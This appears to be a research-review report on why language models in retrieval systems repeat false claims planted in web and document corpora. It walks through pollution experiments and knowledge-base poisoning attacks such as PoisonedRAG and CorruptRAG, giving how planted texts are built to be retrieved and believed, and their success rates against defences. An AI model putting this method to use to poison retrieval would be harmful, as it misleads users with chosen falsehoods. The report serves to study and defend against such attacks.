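# Credulity of language models toward misinformation planted in web and document corpora

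## How a false page reaches a model's answer

A language model can answer many questions from what it retained of its training text, which is called its parametric knowledge. That knowledge has gaps and becomes outdated, so developers increasingly connect models to a search system. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system fetches documents relevant to a question, and the model answers from them. The store of documents, or corpus, may be a company's private files or the indexed web.

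False claims enter web and document corpora by error or by design, and models often repeat them as fact. Researchers call the presence of plausible false documents misinformation pollution, whatever its origin. The resulting wrong answers may occur because the model weighs evidence badly, a weakness that would show even without an attack, or because the system lacks protection against deliberate manipulation.

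### The path of one false claim

In an invented example, a small firm called Larkfield makes a child car seat and has never recalled it. A rival publishes a web page headed "Larkfield recalls child seat over faulty buckle". Some weeks later, a parent asks a chatbot with web search, "Did Larkfield recall its child seat?"

A web host does not phone the firm to check a claim before publication, as a newspaper editor might. Moderation and defamation law mostly take effect after publication, in response to complaints, and Larkfield may not know that the page exists. A search engine's crawler, the program that collects pages, then copies it into the index. Search companies filter out spam and malware, but a tidy page with one false statement resembles neither. A false page is harder to add to a private corpus, because adding files requires permission, but a corpus that takes in public web pages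 takes in their errors too.

The next stage is retrieval. A common type of retriever, the dense retriever, converts the question and every passage into lists of numbers called embeddings, scores each passage by how close its embedding is to the question's, and passes on the few with the highest scores. The score estimates whether a passage is about the question. The rival's page matches the question almost perfectly, and its falsity does not lower the score. It may well outrank Larkfield's own product page, since Larkfield has no reason to mention a recall that never happened. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives a medical example: a peer-reviewed clinical guideline and an AI-generated post on the same topic can have similar embeddings, and a retriever that uses similarity alone has no way to separate them by credibility.

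Retrievers judge even relevance crudely. In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) compared retrievers' scores for pairs of documents that differed in one feature, using 250 questions per feature. The retrievers favoured short documents, and documents that named the subject early, repeatedly and in the question's exact spelling. When a document without the answer combined these features, the retrievers scored it below the document with the answer less than 10% of the time. A short page with "Larkfield" and "child seat" in its first line has most of these features without the rival trying.

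In *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026) found that eight dense retrievers, which are built from language models, tended to favour passages containing the answer that the underlying model already scored as likely. The correlation between that score and the retriever's preference ranged from 0.21 to 0.52. This bias could make a retriever less likely to select a page that misstates a famous fact. But it reflects familiarity rather than truth, so it also favours outdated answers after the facts change, and it doesn't help against a false page about a recall by an obscure manufacturer.

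Developers can add a filter after the retriever. Corrective RAG, described in *Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2026), has an evaluator score each document between −1 and 1 and turns to a web search if every score is low. But the evaluator scores relevance, as the retriever already did, so the rival's page would pass and the system would label the result "Correct". Source-aware reranking addresses the problem more directly because it adds a prior for the reliability of each type of source. However, its published test covered only attacks in which a label on the document revealed the low-credibility source type, and nobody has labelled the rival's new domain. Web search engines also use signals of reputation, such as links from other sites. These help least in a data void, a topic with so few reliable pages that whatever exists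 ranks first.

The reader model, the language model that receives the retrieved passages along with the question, is the first component that could detect a false claim in a passage. It has parametric knowledge, can compare passages, and often receives their web addresses. If it is a search agent, a model that issues its own searches and decides when to stop, it can also look for the safety regulator's list of recalls. But models may not use these abilities. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave six models a claim that rested on an impossible statistic, a confidence interval only 0.06 percentage points wide from a sample of 2,400. When asked to review that claim alone, the models identified the flaw in at least 95% of trials. The researchers then placed claims with impossible statistics in message threads where four sources disagreed. Across three subject areas, the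 impossible figures added about 74% as much influence as valid figures did.

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that models follow a false claim more often when its source seems credible, and are particularly susceptible when it is presented as the official result of a lookup tool. Retrieved passages usually reach a model in much the same way.

Finally, the model writes, "Yes. Larkfield recalled the seat because of a faulty buckle." It could still have limited the damage by attributing the claim to a single unconfirmed website or by declining to answer, and a citation would have helped if the parent opened it. Without these, the parent doesn't see that the domain is unfamiliar or that no other source reported the recall, either of which might have prompted doubt.

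The rival's page makes a false statement about the world. A page could instead carry a planted instruction, such as hidden text telling the model to recommend the rival's seat, which security researchers call prompt injection. That attack works only if the model follows instructions in text it should only read, and it is outside the subject of this report.

The page might also reach a model more slowly, if developers collect it as training data. The claim then becomes part of the model's parametric knowledge and can remain there after the page is gone. By contrast, a claim retrieved at answer time affects answers as soon as the search system finds the page and stops affecting them when the page leaves the index.

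### Belief beyond the evidence

The parent would quite possibly have believed the page too. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* that nobody has the time or capacity to master every subject, so everyone depends on the testimony of others. A person who rejected every unverified statement would learn very little. People can instead watch for signs that a speaker is unreliable or has a motive to mislead. Psychologists call this capacity epistemic vigilance, and *Under the Influence* (2026) treats it as central to learning selectively from others. A careful reader without special knowledge still believes most of what they read, with good reason, because most published statements about ordinary matters are true.

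Credulity means accepting a claim more readily than the evidence warrants. A model accepts a claim when it states it as true or judges it true when asked. A wrong answer does not prove credulity. If every document a system supplies to the model repeats the same falsehood about an obscure product, a careful person with only those documents would probably err too, and the fault lies with the corpus or the retriever.

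Bayes' rule gives the exact amount by which evidence should change a belief. The odds that a claim is true after seeing the evidence equal the odds before seeing it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

Suppose the prior probability of a Larkfield recall is 0.1, or odds of 1 to 9, and a page asserting the recall is three times more likely to exist if the recall happened than if it did not.

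| What the reader finds | Calculation | Probability of a recall |
|---|---|---|
| No page yet | 1/9 | 0.10 |
| One page | 1/9 × 3 | 0.25 |
| Five independent pages | 1/9 × 3⁵ = 27 | 0.96 |
| Five copies by one author | 1/9 × 3 | 0.25 |

The copies add no evidence because the author would have posted them whether or not the recall took place. Given the first page, each further copy has a likelihood ratio of 1. A credulous reader who treats the copies as independent pages will do the arithmetic correctly, multiplying the odds by three five times, but arrive at a probability of 0.96 when the evidence supports 0.25.

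*Split the Labor* (2026), which applies the same rule to pooling answers from several sources, also treats an informed source's silence as evidence against a claim. If the regulator publishes every recall and lists none for Larkfield, the probability should fall, probably to well below 0.1.

Real sources often fall between full independence and copying, as when two reporters read the same press release and one also calls the firm. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) calculated exactly how much agreeing reports should count in a simple case where each report is right 65% of the time. They measured the dependence between reports from one source by the correlation between their errors. At a correlation of 0, three agreeing reports count as 3 independent ones and raise the probability of a claim that started at even odds to 0.86. They count as 1.70 independent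 reports at a correlation of 0.3 (probability 0.74), 1.27 at 0.6 (0.69) and 1 when they are copies (0.65).

A blanket instruction to count each source once can make a model too sceptical. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed that instruction in all 744 test cases where the reports erred independently, and their estimates were further from the correct probabilities than without it.

Experiments with copied news suggest that some models make the mistake in the illustration. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) asked four models to judge 80 false claims about invented people. Without a report, the models accepted at most 1% of the claims. Llama 3.2 and phi4, both small models from 2024, accepted 6% and 21% with one report, and 71% and 90% with three identical reports from different outlets. Adding a note that the three reports were reprints of a single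 wire story made no significant difference to either model. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model from 2025, accepted 64% with one report and 76% with three, a difference that could be due to chance. With the note, it accepted none.

Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 93% of the claims based on one report. This is weaker evidence of credulity than the jump in phi4, although it looks like the worst result of the four. It may be reasonable to believe one newspaper report about an unremarkable stranger, and the models had no other way to tell the false claims from true ones. Two more copies of the same report give no further reason to believe it.

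Seemingly independent sources can share an origin even when nobody has planted anything. In a sample of 200,000 news articles from 2017 to 2019, Metales and colleagues linked 18.9% to a near-copy at another outlet, mostly through news agencies, shared ownership and syndication. Their text-matching detector caught 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of 200 articles that a language model had reworded. Models can also agree with each other because they rely on the same source. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) describes an experiment with agents that read a shared feed. Acceptance of a rumour stayed above 50% both under majority voting and under review by a judge with access to the original material.

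A reader can also err by giving too little weight to the prior. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, estimated how much weight models give their initial view of an answer when outside evidence proposes a different one. Bayes' rule gives the prior a weight of 1, but on arithmetic problems nine models gave it weights between 0.20 and 0.65. Applied to the prior odds in the Larkfield illustration, such weights would let a single page raise the probability to between 0.42 and 0.66, instead of the correct 0.25. Arithmetic problems are very different from web pages, so this result shows the direction of the error but gives little indication of its size on the web.

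### Two diagnoses

One explanation for language models' credulity is that they judge evidence poorly. When weighing a claim, they fail to account for what they already know and for the reliability, independence and number of its sources. If so, ordinary falsehoods should get into answers, even when written by people who know nothing about retrieval, and honest errors should do so about as often as lies. Signs of a source's reliability should have little effect on the answer, even when the model can identify them.

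Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tested the use of such cues in 13 models. Two sources disagreed; one had been right in 7 of 8 earlier cases and the other in 4 of 8. The researchers then swapped the two track records and changed nothing else. Most of the stronger models could almost always identify the source with the better record. Yet the swap shifted choices by 0 percentage points in Qwen3.8-27B, 6 in GPT-5.4, 33 in Claude Opus 4.7 and 100 in GPT-6 Sol. At least for this cue, the diagnosis fits some current models closely and fails for others, so it cannot describe a fixed limit of language models in general.

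The rival diagnosis is poor adversarial robustness, meaning that the system copes with ordinary documents, including those with errors, but gives wrong answers when someone deliberately manipulates its input. If this is right, attacks should succeed mainly when the attacker has tuned the text to the retriever or the reader model, or has rigged the ranking, and a plain false page should mostly fail. The typical attack is knowledge-base poisoning, in which an attacker inserts texts designed to make a system give a chosen false answer to a chosen question. Researchers usually measure it by the attack success rate, the share of targeted questions for which the system gives the chosen false answer.

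That measure alone does not settle the dispute. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested 13 attacks on several sets of questions. On Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, one well-known attack's success rate fell from 62% to 11% when the researchers added more texts with the correct answer to the corpus. The success rate of another attack, whose designers had optimised each text individually, fell from 88% to 50%. The robustness diagnosis predicts this advantage for optimised texts. But the added correct texts also crowded many planted texts out of the search results, so the drop reflects both what the retriever passed on and how the reader model weighed it.

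The two diagnoses may also hold at different stages. Larkfield's rival might need to buy links to reach the first page of results, but once there, it might need only a plain sentence to get the model to accept the claim. Separating the stages requires an experiment that controls which documents the reader model receives and compares a plain falsehood with an engineered one.

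## One fake document per question: the 2023 pollution experiment

Pan, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models*, added one fake document per question to two large corpora and measured how far the accuracy of four question-answering systems fell. They compared plain falsehoods with text written for a machine and recorded how often the retriever returned each kind, but they did not control which documents reached the reader model.

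*Attacking Open-domain Question Answering by Injecting Misinformation* had tested the idea in 2021 by adding false passages to a Wikipedia corpus. Human writers produced 2,023 of them, and BART, an early language model, generated thousands more. Text from models of that generation sometimes contained mistakes of grammar and common sense. For the 2023 experiment, Pan and colleagues used GPT-3.5, a 2022 OpenAI model that wrote fluently, and estimated that a 200-word fake would cost one to four cents.

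### Four kinds of fake

For each question, GPT-3.5 first produced a short, plausible wrong answer. One question was what minimum effectiveness Anthony Fauci, the director of the US institute for infectious diseases, hoped in June 2020 that a COVID-19 vaccine would have. The correct answer was 70 to 75%, and GPT-3.5 gave 50%.

The researchers then made fakes in four ways. For a hallucinated article, GPT-3.5 wrote a background document from the question alone, so any falsehood was the model's own error. For an invented article, it also received the wrong answer and wrote a document supporting it, as a propagandist might. For an edited article, it changed as few details as possible in a genuine text to make it support the wrong answer. The last kind was only a list of ten rephrasings of the wrong answer.

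No one chose a false claim for the hallucinated articles to support, and many of them were presumably correct. Their effect on accuracy therefore understates the harm of a hallucination that is false.

The first set, NQ-1500, had 1,500 questions from Natural Questions, and the systems searched Wikipedia for the answers. The second, CovidNews, had 1,534 questions about COVID-19 news from 2020, with news articles as the corpus. The researchers split all documents into 100-word passages, 21 million from Wikipedia and 3.3 million from the news articles. The fakes made up at most 0.02% of the Wikipedia corpus and about 0.1% of the news corpus.

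Each system combined one of two retrievers with one of two readers. The retrievers were DPR, a dense retriever, and BM25, a keyword retriever that ranks passages by the words they share with the question. The readers were Fusion-in-Decoder (FiD), a model trained on Natural Questions to answer from many passages at once, and GPT-3.5 itself. FiD received 100 passages, while GPT-3.5 could take only ten.

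The table gives exact-match accuracy, the percentage of questions for which the system's answer matched an accepted answer word for word. Any wrong answer lowers this figure, not just the planted one, so it is not an attack success rate.

| System and questions | Clean corpus | Hallucinated | Invented | Edited | Rephrasings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense + FiD, Wikipedia | 49.73 | 47.40 | 42.27 | 42.80 | 30.53 |
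| Dense + FiD, news | 23.60 | 20.14 | 15.65 | 19.30 | 11.73 |
| Dense + GPT-3.5, Wikipedia | 37.13 | 35.07 | 30.07 | 27.33 | 23.67 |
| Dense + GPT-3.5, news | 20.47 | 16.75 | 13.75 | 15.38 | 9.32 |
| Keyword + FiD, Wikipedia | 41.20 | 39.27 | 32.87 | 32.40 | 14.60 |
| Keyword + FiD, news | 29.01 | 18.93 | 13.47 | 23.13 | 9.07 |
| Keyword + GPT-3.5, Wikipedia | 28.20 | 28.33 | 22.60 | 19.20 | 3.53 |
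| Keyword + GPT-3.5, news | 32.59 | 19.80 | 13.40 | 24.67 | 8.60 |

The three kinds of deliberate fake cut accuracy, relative to the clean score, by 14% to 54% with the dense retriever and by 20% to 87% with the keyword retriever. In the worst case, accuracy fell from 28.20 to 3.53.

### Why crude repetition did the most harm

The rephrasings produced the lowest score in every row. With the keyword retriever, this was largely because they were retrieved more often. Each rephrasing reuses most of the question's words, and at least one reached the top ten for 96.8% of the Wikipedia questions, compared with 29.4% for invented articles. Unlike the passages in later poisoning attacks, the rephrasings were not tuned to a particular retriever.

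The dense retriever gave the rephrasings no such advantage. It put them in the top ten for 48.9% of the Wikipedia questions and edited articles for 67.1%, yet GPT-3.5 lost more accuracy to the rephrasings. The published figures allow a rough estimate of GPT-3.5's accuracy when a fake was retrieved. The estimate assumes that fakes reached easy and hard questions alike, so that GPT-3.5 kept its clean accuracy of 37% where no fake appeared. Its accuracy on the remaining questions then follows by subtraction.

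| Kind of fake | Questions with a fake in the top ten | Overall accuracy | Implied accuracy where a fake appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented | 49.7% | 30.1% | 23% |
| Edited | 67.1% | 27.3% | 23% |
| Rephrasings | 48.9% | 23.7% | 10% |

That assumption fails on the news questions. Invented articles reached only 18.6% of the top-ten lists there but lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy by 6.7 points, whereas an even spread would allow a loss of at most 3.8 points.

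As a rough guide, though, GPT-3.5 lost more than a third of its correct answers to one plain false article, and nearly three quarters to a list of rephrasings. At most about two of the ten passages per question were fake, so the rest were normally genuine. Losing so many answers to an ordinary falsehood when most passages were genuine suggests that the model judges evidence poorly. The further loss from the rephrasings fits the robustness diagnosis better, because their only purpose is to influence a machine. But the weakness they exploit, counting copies as separate evidence, is still a fault of judgment.

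Pan and colleagues attribute the result to training, which teaches reader models to extract an answer from any plausible passage they receive. They add that people would spot the rephrasings more easily than the other fakes. This is likely, since a rephrased page makes the same statement ten times, but they did not test it. Their test with people covered only invented articles. Three students rated 50 of these and 50 Wikipedia passages, and were correct about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

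A later experiment isolates the effect of repetition on language models. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 openly downloadable models two conflicting tables of facts about an invented person, place or product. One table was attributed to a government agency and the other to a social media user. When the researchers printed the user's table twice under the same name, all 13 models preferred the user's version. When they instead named two different users above a single copy, the models still preferred the government's version, so the number of sources had little effect.

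### News questions and longer lists of passages

Invented articles cut accuracy by 33% to 59% on the news questions and by 14% to 20% on the Wikipedia questions. Hallucinated articles also did more harm on news in all four systems. However, edited articles reduced GPT-3.5's accuracy by a slightly smaller proportion on news than on Wikipedia questions, and the largest drop in the experiment was on Wikipedia questions.

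The main reason seems to be that the news corpus held less evidence for the correct answers. The dense retriever's top 100 passages included the correct answer for 82.7% of the Wikipedia questions but only 57.8% of the news questions. The first passage containing it ranked 8th on average for Wikipedia and 18th for news. GPT-3.5 read only ten passages, so on news it must often have seen a fake passage and none with the right answer. This part of the damage therefore comes from the corpus and the retriever, and is little evidence of poor judgment by GPT-3.5.

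The hallucinated articles cut accuracy by 15% to 39% on news and by at most 6% on Wikipedia questions. Pan and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 had learned so much from Wikipedia that it made fewer errors on Wikipedia's topics. The large losses on news are the closest thing in the experiment to pollution without an attacker.

When the researchers gave the reader more passages, so that the fake formed a smaller share of what it read, the relative loss of accuracy stayed about the same or grew. They cite earlier evidence that readers rely on a few highly relevant passages, however many they receive. A longer list is also more likely to include a fake. For the Wikipedia questions, the dense retriever's top ten included an invented article in 49.7% of cases and its top 100 in 82.3%.

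### Three defences

The researchers first tried to filter out the fakes. They trained a small classifier to tell GPT-3.5's passages from human ones and scored it on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect separation. It scored between 91 and almost 100 when trained on fakes of the same kind, but between 51 and 65 when trained on other machine-written text about Wikipedia topics. The lower scores are more realistic, because an operator rarely knows which model a propagandist uses. The classifier also detects machine authorship rather than falsehood, so it would let through a lie written by a person and remove an accurate page written by a model.

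The other two defences changed how the reader model worked. One added a warning to the prompt, for instance that some passages "may be designed to mislead you". The other, called divide-and-vote, split the retrieved passages into groups by relevance, had the reader answer separately from each group, and took the most common answer.

| Kind of fake | No defence | Warning | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
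| Invented | 30.07 | 32.53 (+8%) | 33.33 (+11%) |
| Edited | 27.33 | 25.47 (−7%) | 30.67 (+12%) |
| Rephrasings | 23.67 | 23.67 (0%) | 29.00 (+23%) |

The figures for the undefended system are those of GPT-3.5 with ten passages from the dense retriever on the Wikipedia questions, as a comparison with the main results shows. The paper's caption mislabels this system as FiD with 50 passages.

The warning barely helped. Averaged over the three kinds of fake, GPT-3.5 scored 27.2 with it and 27.0 without it. The researchers tried five wordings on a random sample of 300 questions, which is small enough that a two-point difference could easily be due to chance. A warning that some passages are false doesn't help the model find them.

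GPT-3.5 was also poor at following instructions by current standards, so the result might have been out of date within a year or two, but later tests have had only slightly better results. Schuster and colleagues told their models to assess the credibility of each source and to disregard simple repetition. This reduced the effect of the repeated table, but usually not enough to restore the models' original preferences. In *SafeSearch*, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025) placed one unreliable website among real search results and found that a reminder in the prompt gave search agents limited protection.

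The most recent of these tests also shows that the models could have caught the falsehoods. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied agents that search over many steps and then write a report. One false document raised the share of reports endorsing its conclusion from 0% to 54.7%, and adding more produced no consistent increase. An instruction to treat every claim as unverified until corroborated reduced the share, but not to zero. Yet the researchers had kept only documents that all five models classified as misleading when asked to check them with a search tool. Three of those models then ran inside the agents.

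Voting did better in 2023, and it helped most against the rephrasings, likely because a fake confined to one group can affect only one vote, however many times its claim is repeated there. But in the best configuration, five readers received ten passages each, so the voting system used 50 passages while the undefended system used ten. Some of the gain may come from correct answers in lower-ranked passages. All three scores stayed below the clean score of 37.13, and the system needed five model calls per question.

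### Newer models and subtler fakes

Eletter, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, tested more recent models and removed the retriever from the comparison. For each question, they collected 20 passages from the web and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, rewrite every one. Each rewrite had to stay fluent, neutral and on topic, keep 50% to 80% of the original's words, and contain at least one checkable error. Some rewrites changed a single fact, for example by placing the seat of the International Criminal Court in Geneva instead of The Hague. Others contradicted a key claim, framed true statements misleadingly, or invented details such as a committee or a study.

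Each model then wrote long answers under four conditions: with no passages, with the 20 genuine ones, with ten genuine and ten rewritten ones, and with 20 rewritten ones. An automatic scorer split each answer into claims and checked them against a fresh web search. The score runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when an answer contains enough claims and they are correct. The figures below are averages over four sets of questions, for models with no defence applied.

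| Model | No passages | All genuine | Half rewritten | All rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 75.88 | 85.32 | 53.88 | 39.87 |
| GPT-5-mini | 70.33 | 82.69 | 54.40 | 37.69 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.62 | 70.64 | 41.71 | 25.11 |
| Mistral-7B | 69.73 | 82.15 | 45.12 | 32.67 |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.75 | 72.11 | 46.64 | 30.89 |

With half the passages rewritten, every model did worse than with no passages. Genuine passages had raised GPT-5-mini's score by 12 points, and rewriting half of them lowered it by 28. GPT-5-mini, from 2025, was no more resistant than GPT-4o-mini. But all five models are small, and the companies' strongest systems may do better.

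The experiment also used a heavy dose of misinformation. By comparison, when Dong and colleagues sampled 8,933 top-ranked search results, they classed 4.3% as content farms or similarly unreliable sites. Not every error in the scores is a failure to weigh evidence, because a long answer draws on many details, and a model cannot detect a false one by comparing passages if only one passage mentions it.

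Two results nevertheless suggest that the models judged the passages poorly. On LongFact, one of the four sets, GPT-5-mini scored 85.84 from its parametric knowledge alone and 50.58 with 20 rewritten passages. It could evidently answer these questions mostly correctly, but the passages displaced those answers. Scores also collapsed when half the passages were rewritten. GPT-4o-mini had corrupted each passage separately, so the false versions tended to contradict one another while the genuine ones agreed. A model could have used this pattern by comparing the passages, as the defence that Eletter and colleagues propose does. The undefended models received the same 20 passages and repeated many of the errors.

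## Poisoned knowledge bases: PoisonedRAG and the attacks after it

The 2023 pollution experiment measured how much accuracy a system loses when fakes enter its corpus, but an attacker usually wants a particular answer. Larkfield's rival needs the chatbot to answer "yes" to the question about a recall, and gains nothing if it gets the seat's weight wrong. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) describes a knowledge-base poisoning attack designed to produce such chosen answers, and researchers have used it as a baseline for later attacks. With five planted texts per question among 2,681,468 clean ones, the attack succeeded on 97% of the targeted questions from Natural Questions.

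Five texts are a tiny fraction of a corpus of 2.7 million, but the reader model received only five passages per question, and nearly all of them were planted.

### The attacker's goal and the two conditions

The attacker picks some questions and a false answer to each, and can add a few texts to the corpus, for example by editing Wikipedia or publishing a web page. Zou and colleagues cite an earlier, conservative estimate that an attacker could edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. The attacker cannot read the corpus and cannot query or inspect the reader model. In the black-box version of the attack, the attacker cannot query or inspect the retriever either. In the white-box version, the attacker has a copy of the retriever, which is realistic when a developer uses a public one, as Nvidia's ChatRTX does by default.

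The researchers write the goal as an optimisation problem. Q₁ to Q_M are the targeted questions, R₁ to R_M the attacker's answers, D the clean corpus and Γ the planted texts. E(Qᵢ; D ∪ Γ) stands for the k passages that the retriever ranks highest for question i once the planted texts are in the corpus. The attacker looks for the Γ that maximises

(1/M) × Σᵢ 1[ LLM(Qᵢ, E(Qᵢ; D ∪ Γ)) = Rᵢ ]

The term 1[…] equals 1 when the model gives the attacker's answer and 0 otherwise, so the expression is the attack success rate.

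An attacker who can see neither the corpus nor the model cannot solve this problem directly, so Zou and colleagues replace it with two conditions that each planted text should meet. The retrieval condition requires the text to be among the k passages the retriever returns, so its embedding must be close to the question's. The generation condition requires the reader model to give the attacker's answer when that text is its only context.

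A text can meet one condition and fail the other. For example, a document that only repeats the question would rank near the top but contain no answer. The researchers therefore combined two parts in each text, one that resembles the question and a passage of about 30 words that asserts the false answer. GPT-4 wrote these passages and needed one to three attempts on average. In the white-box version, the researchers also adjusted the first part word by word to raise the retriever's score.

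The table gives PoisonedRAG's results for the parts tested separately and together in the black-box version. "Places" is the share of the five retrieved passages that were planted, and "success" is the attack success rate. HotpotQA's questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article, and MS-MARCO's corpus consists of web documents.

| Planted text | Natural Questions: places, success | HotpotQA: places, success | MS-MARCO: places, success |
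|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 100%, 3% | 100%, 6% | 100%, 2% |
| False passage only | 48%, 69% | 99%, 100% | 36%, 57% |
| Both parts | 96%, 97% | 100%, 99% | 89%, 91% |

The middle row, which shows results for the false passage on its own, matters most for the dispute between the two diagnoses. Such a passage is close to an ordinary falsehood, since nobody has tuned it to the retriever. It succeeded every time on HotpotQA. On the other two datasets, the retriever missed more than half of these passages and the success rate fell. Tuning seems mainly to have helped passages get retrieved, rather than to have made their claims more convincing. Knowing the retriever's internals added little, as the white-box version also reached 97% on Natural Questions.

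### What the model read in the 97% test

The main test used 100 questions, with Contriever as the dense retriever and PaLM 2, a 2023 Google model, as the language model. The researchers planted five texts for each question, about 0.0002% of the corpus, and the retriever returned five passages. On average, 96% of the passages the model read were planted.

A careful person given only those five passages could check them only against memory. The prompt also discouraged the model from relying on its memory, since it told the model to answer from the passages and to reply "I don't know" if they did not contain the answer. The 97% therefore mostly measures how easily an attacker can fill the search results. It is weak evidence of how well the model weighs conflicting claims, because the model saw hardly any.

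Automatic scoring slightly inflated some of the figures because it counted a success whenever the attacker's answer appeared anywhere in the model's reply. When the researchers read the replies themselves, the success rate rose to 98% for PaLM 2 but fell from 97% to 92% for GPT-4. In one case, the planted text said its claim was true in an alternate universe. GPT-4 repeated this and then named the real composer of *The Phantom of the Opera*. So GPT-4 could recall the right answer, and gave it when the text supplied a reason for doubt.

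A less prominent test in the same paper comes closer to testing the model's judgment. The researchers gave PaLM 2 five texts, set how many of them were planted, and used genuine passages for the rest. These are the success rates for the black-box version of the attack.

| Planted texts among the five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
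| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

One planted text among four genuine ones was enough for the attack to succeed about half the time. The genuine passages did not necessarily all contradict the planted one, because a passage can be on the right topic without containing the answer. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, had GPT-4o-mini examine the top five passages from a clean corpus for each of 50 Natural Questions queries. For most queries, fewer than three passages supported the correct answer. A single planted text therefore often competed with only one or two passages that supported the correct answer, and sometimes with none.

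A success rate near 50% is modest evidence of poor judgment by PaLM 2, though the prompt discouraged it from using its parametric knowledge. A reader guessing between two passages would also be wrong about half the time, and PaLM 2 should have done better than guessing because many of the false answers were implausible. GPT-4 had made them up more or less at random, and one gave diamond as the most stable mineral at the Earth's surface.

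The success rate also fell when the system retrieved more passages than the attacker had planted. With 50 passages, five of them planted, it was 41% on HotpotQA for the black-box version and 43% for the white-box version. Extra passages dilute a false claim only if more of them contain the true answer, and most of the other 45 were probably off topic. HotpotQA's makers marked only about two passages per question as relevant, so the planted texts may still have been a majority of the passages that answered the question.

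### Paraphrasing and simple filters

Zou and colleagues tested whether a system could avoid retrieving the planted texts, which resemble the targeted question, by rewording the question before it searches. They had GPT-4 write five paraphrases of each question. The black-box attack's success rate fell from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions, from 99% to 93% on HotpotQA and from 91% to 79% on MS-MARCO. Most planted texts still ranked near the top because a paraphrase keeps the question's meaning, and a dense retriever matches meaning as well as wording. This also implies that an attacker does not need to guess a user's exact words.

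The researchers then tried to filter out planted texts by their perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model. Garbled text has high perplexity, but ordinary questions and text written by GPT-4 don't, so any threshold strict enough to catch most planted texts also removed a large share of clean ones. There is some doubt about how the paper calculated perplexity, because the tool it names splits text into tokens and doesn't estimate how predictable they are. But in a later benchmark of poisoning attacks, Zhang and colleagues also found that a perplexity filter helped little, lowering the success rate of black-box PoisonedRAG only from 62% to 60%.

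Removing exact duplicates made no difference, since GPT-4 had worded each text differently. An operator is also unlikely to notice the attack by accident. Among 1,000 questions the attacker had not targeted, the retriever returned texts planted in the black-box attack for only 0.3%, and no answers changed.

Like the 2023 experiment's classifier for machine-written text, all these filters examine a text's form and cannot tell whether its claim is false.

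### One planted text against genuine ones

In their 2025 attack paper, Zhang and colleagues argue that PoisonedRAG is effective only when planted texts outnumber the retrieved texts with the correct answer, and that planting so many takes a lot of effort and is easier to detect. Their own attack, CorruptRAG, uses only one planted text per question.

A CorruptRAG text matches the question, and it describes the correct answer as outdated and the false one as recently confirmed. One version follows a fixed template, and in the other a language model rewrites the template as continuous prose. The attacker must know the correct answer, which PoisonedRAG does not require.

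The researchers tested both versions on 100 questions from each of the same three sets, again with five retrieved passages. The models answering the questions were OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. CorruptRAG succeeded on 84% to 98% of the questions, depending on the model, the question set and the version. Black-box PoisonedRAG, limited to one text, succeeded on 52% to 83%, so the claim that it needs a majority is too strong.

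The retriever returned the planted text for at least 95% of the questions with either attack, so the gap in their success must come mainly from how the models treated the texts. The attacks' success can be roughly divided between the two diagnoses. A single text that merely asserts a falsehood succeeded at least half the time, which fits the judgment diagnosis because nothing in the text was designed to defeat the other passages. CorruptRAG's additional success fits the robustness diagnosis, because an honest author with a mistaken belief would rarely write a text that discredits contrary evidence in advance.

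To test whether CorruptRAG works as a disguised instruction, and so as a form of prompt injection, Zhang and colleagues told GPT-4-turbo to ignore any instructions below the system prompt. On Natural Questions, the success rate of an ordinary prompt injection fell from 78% to 63%, while the rates of the two CorruptRAG versions stayed at 94% and 92%. The model apparently took CorruptRAG's texts as information rather than as instructions.

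Accepting newer information is often right. When a television series gains a season, a model should trust a page that records the change over older ones. But GPT-4o-mini also accepted "updates" to answers that could not have changed. It named Brazil instead of Uruguay as host and winner of the first football World Cup, and the mitochondrion instead of the nucleus as the centre of heredity in a cell. A reader who weighed the World Cup claim against general knowledge would doubt that new data could change the result of a tournament played in 1930.

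In the paper's hardest test, the researchers added five texts with the correct answer to the corpus for each question and doubled the number of retrieved passages to ten. They used GPT-4o-mini as the reader.

| Questions | PoisonedRAG, one text: before, after | CorruptRAG, template: before, after | CorruptRAG, rewritten: before, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 69%, 14% | 97%, 80% | 95%, 81% |
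| HotpotQA | 83%, 1% | 98%, 74% | 97%, 74% |
| MS-MARCO | 69%, 17% | 92%, 72% | 96%, 77% |

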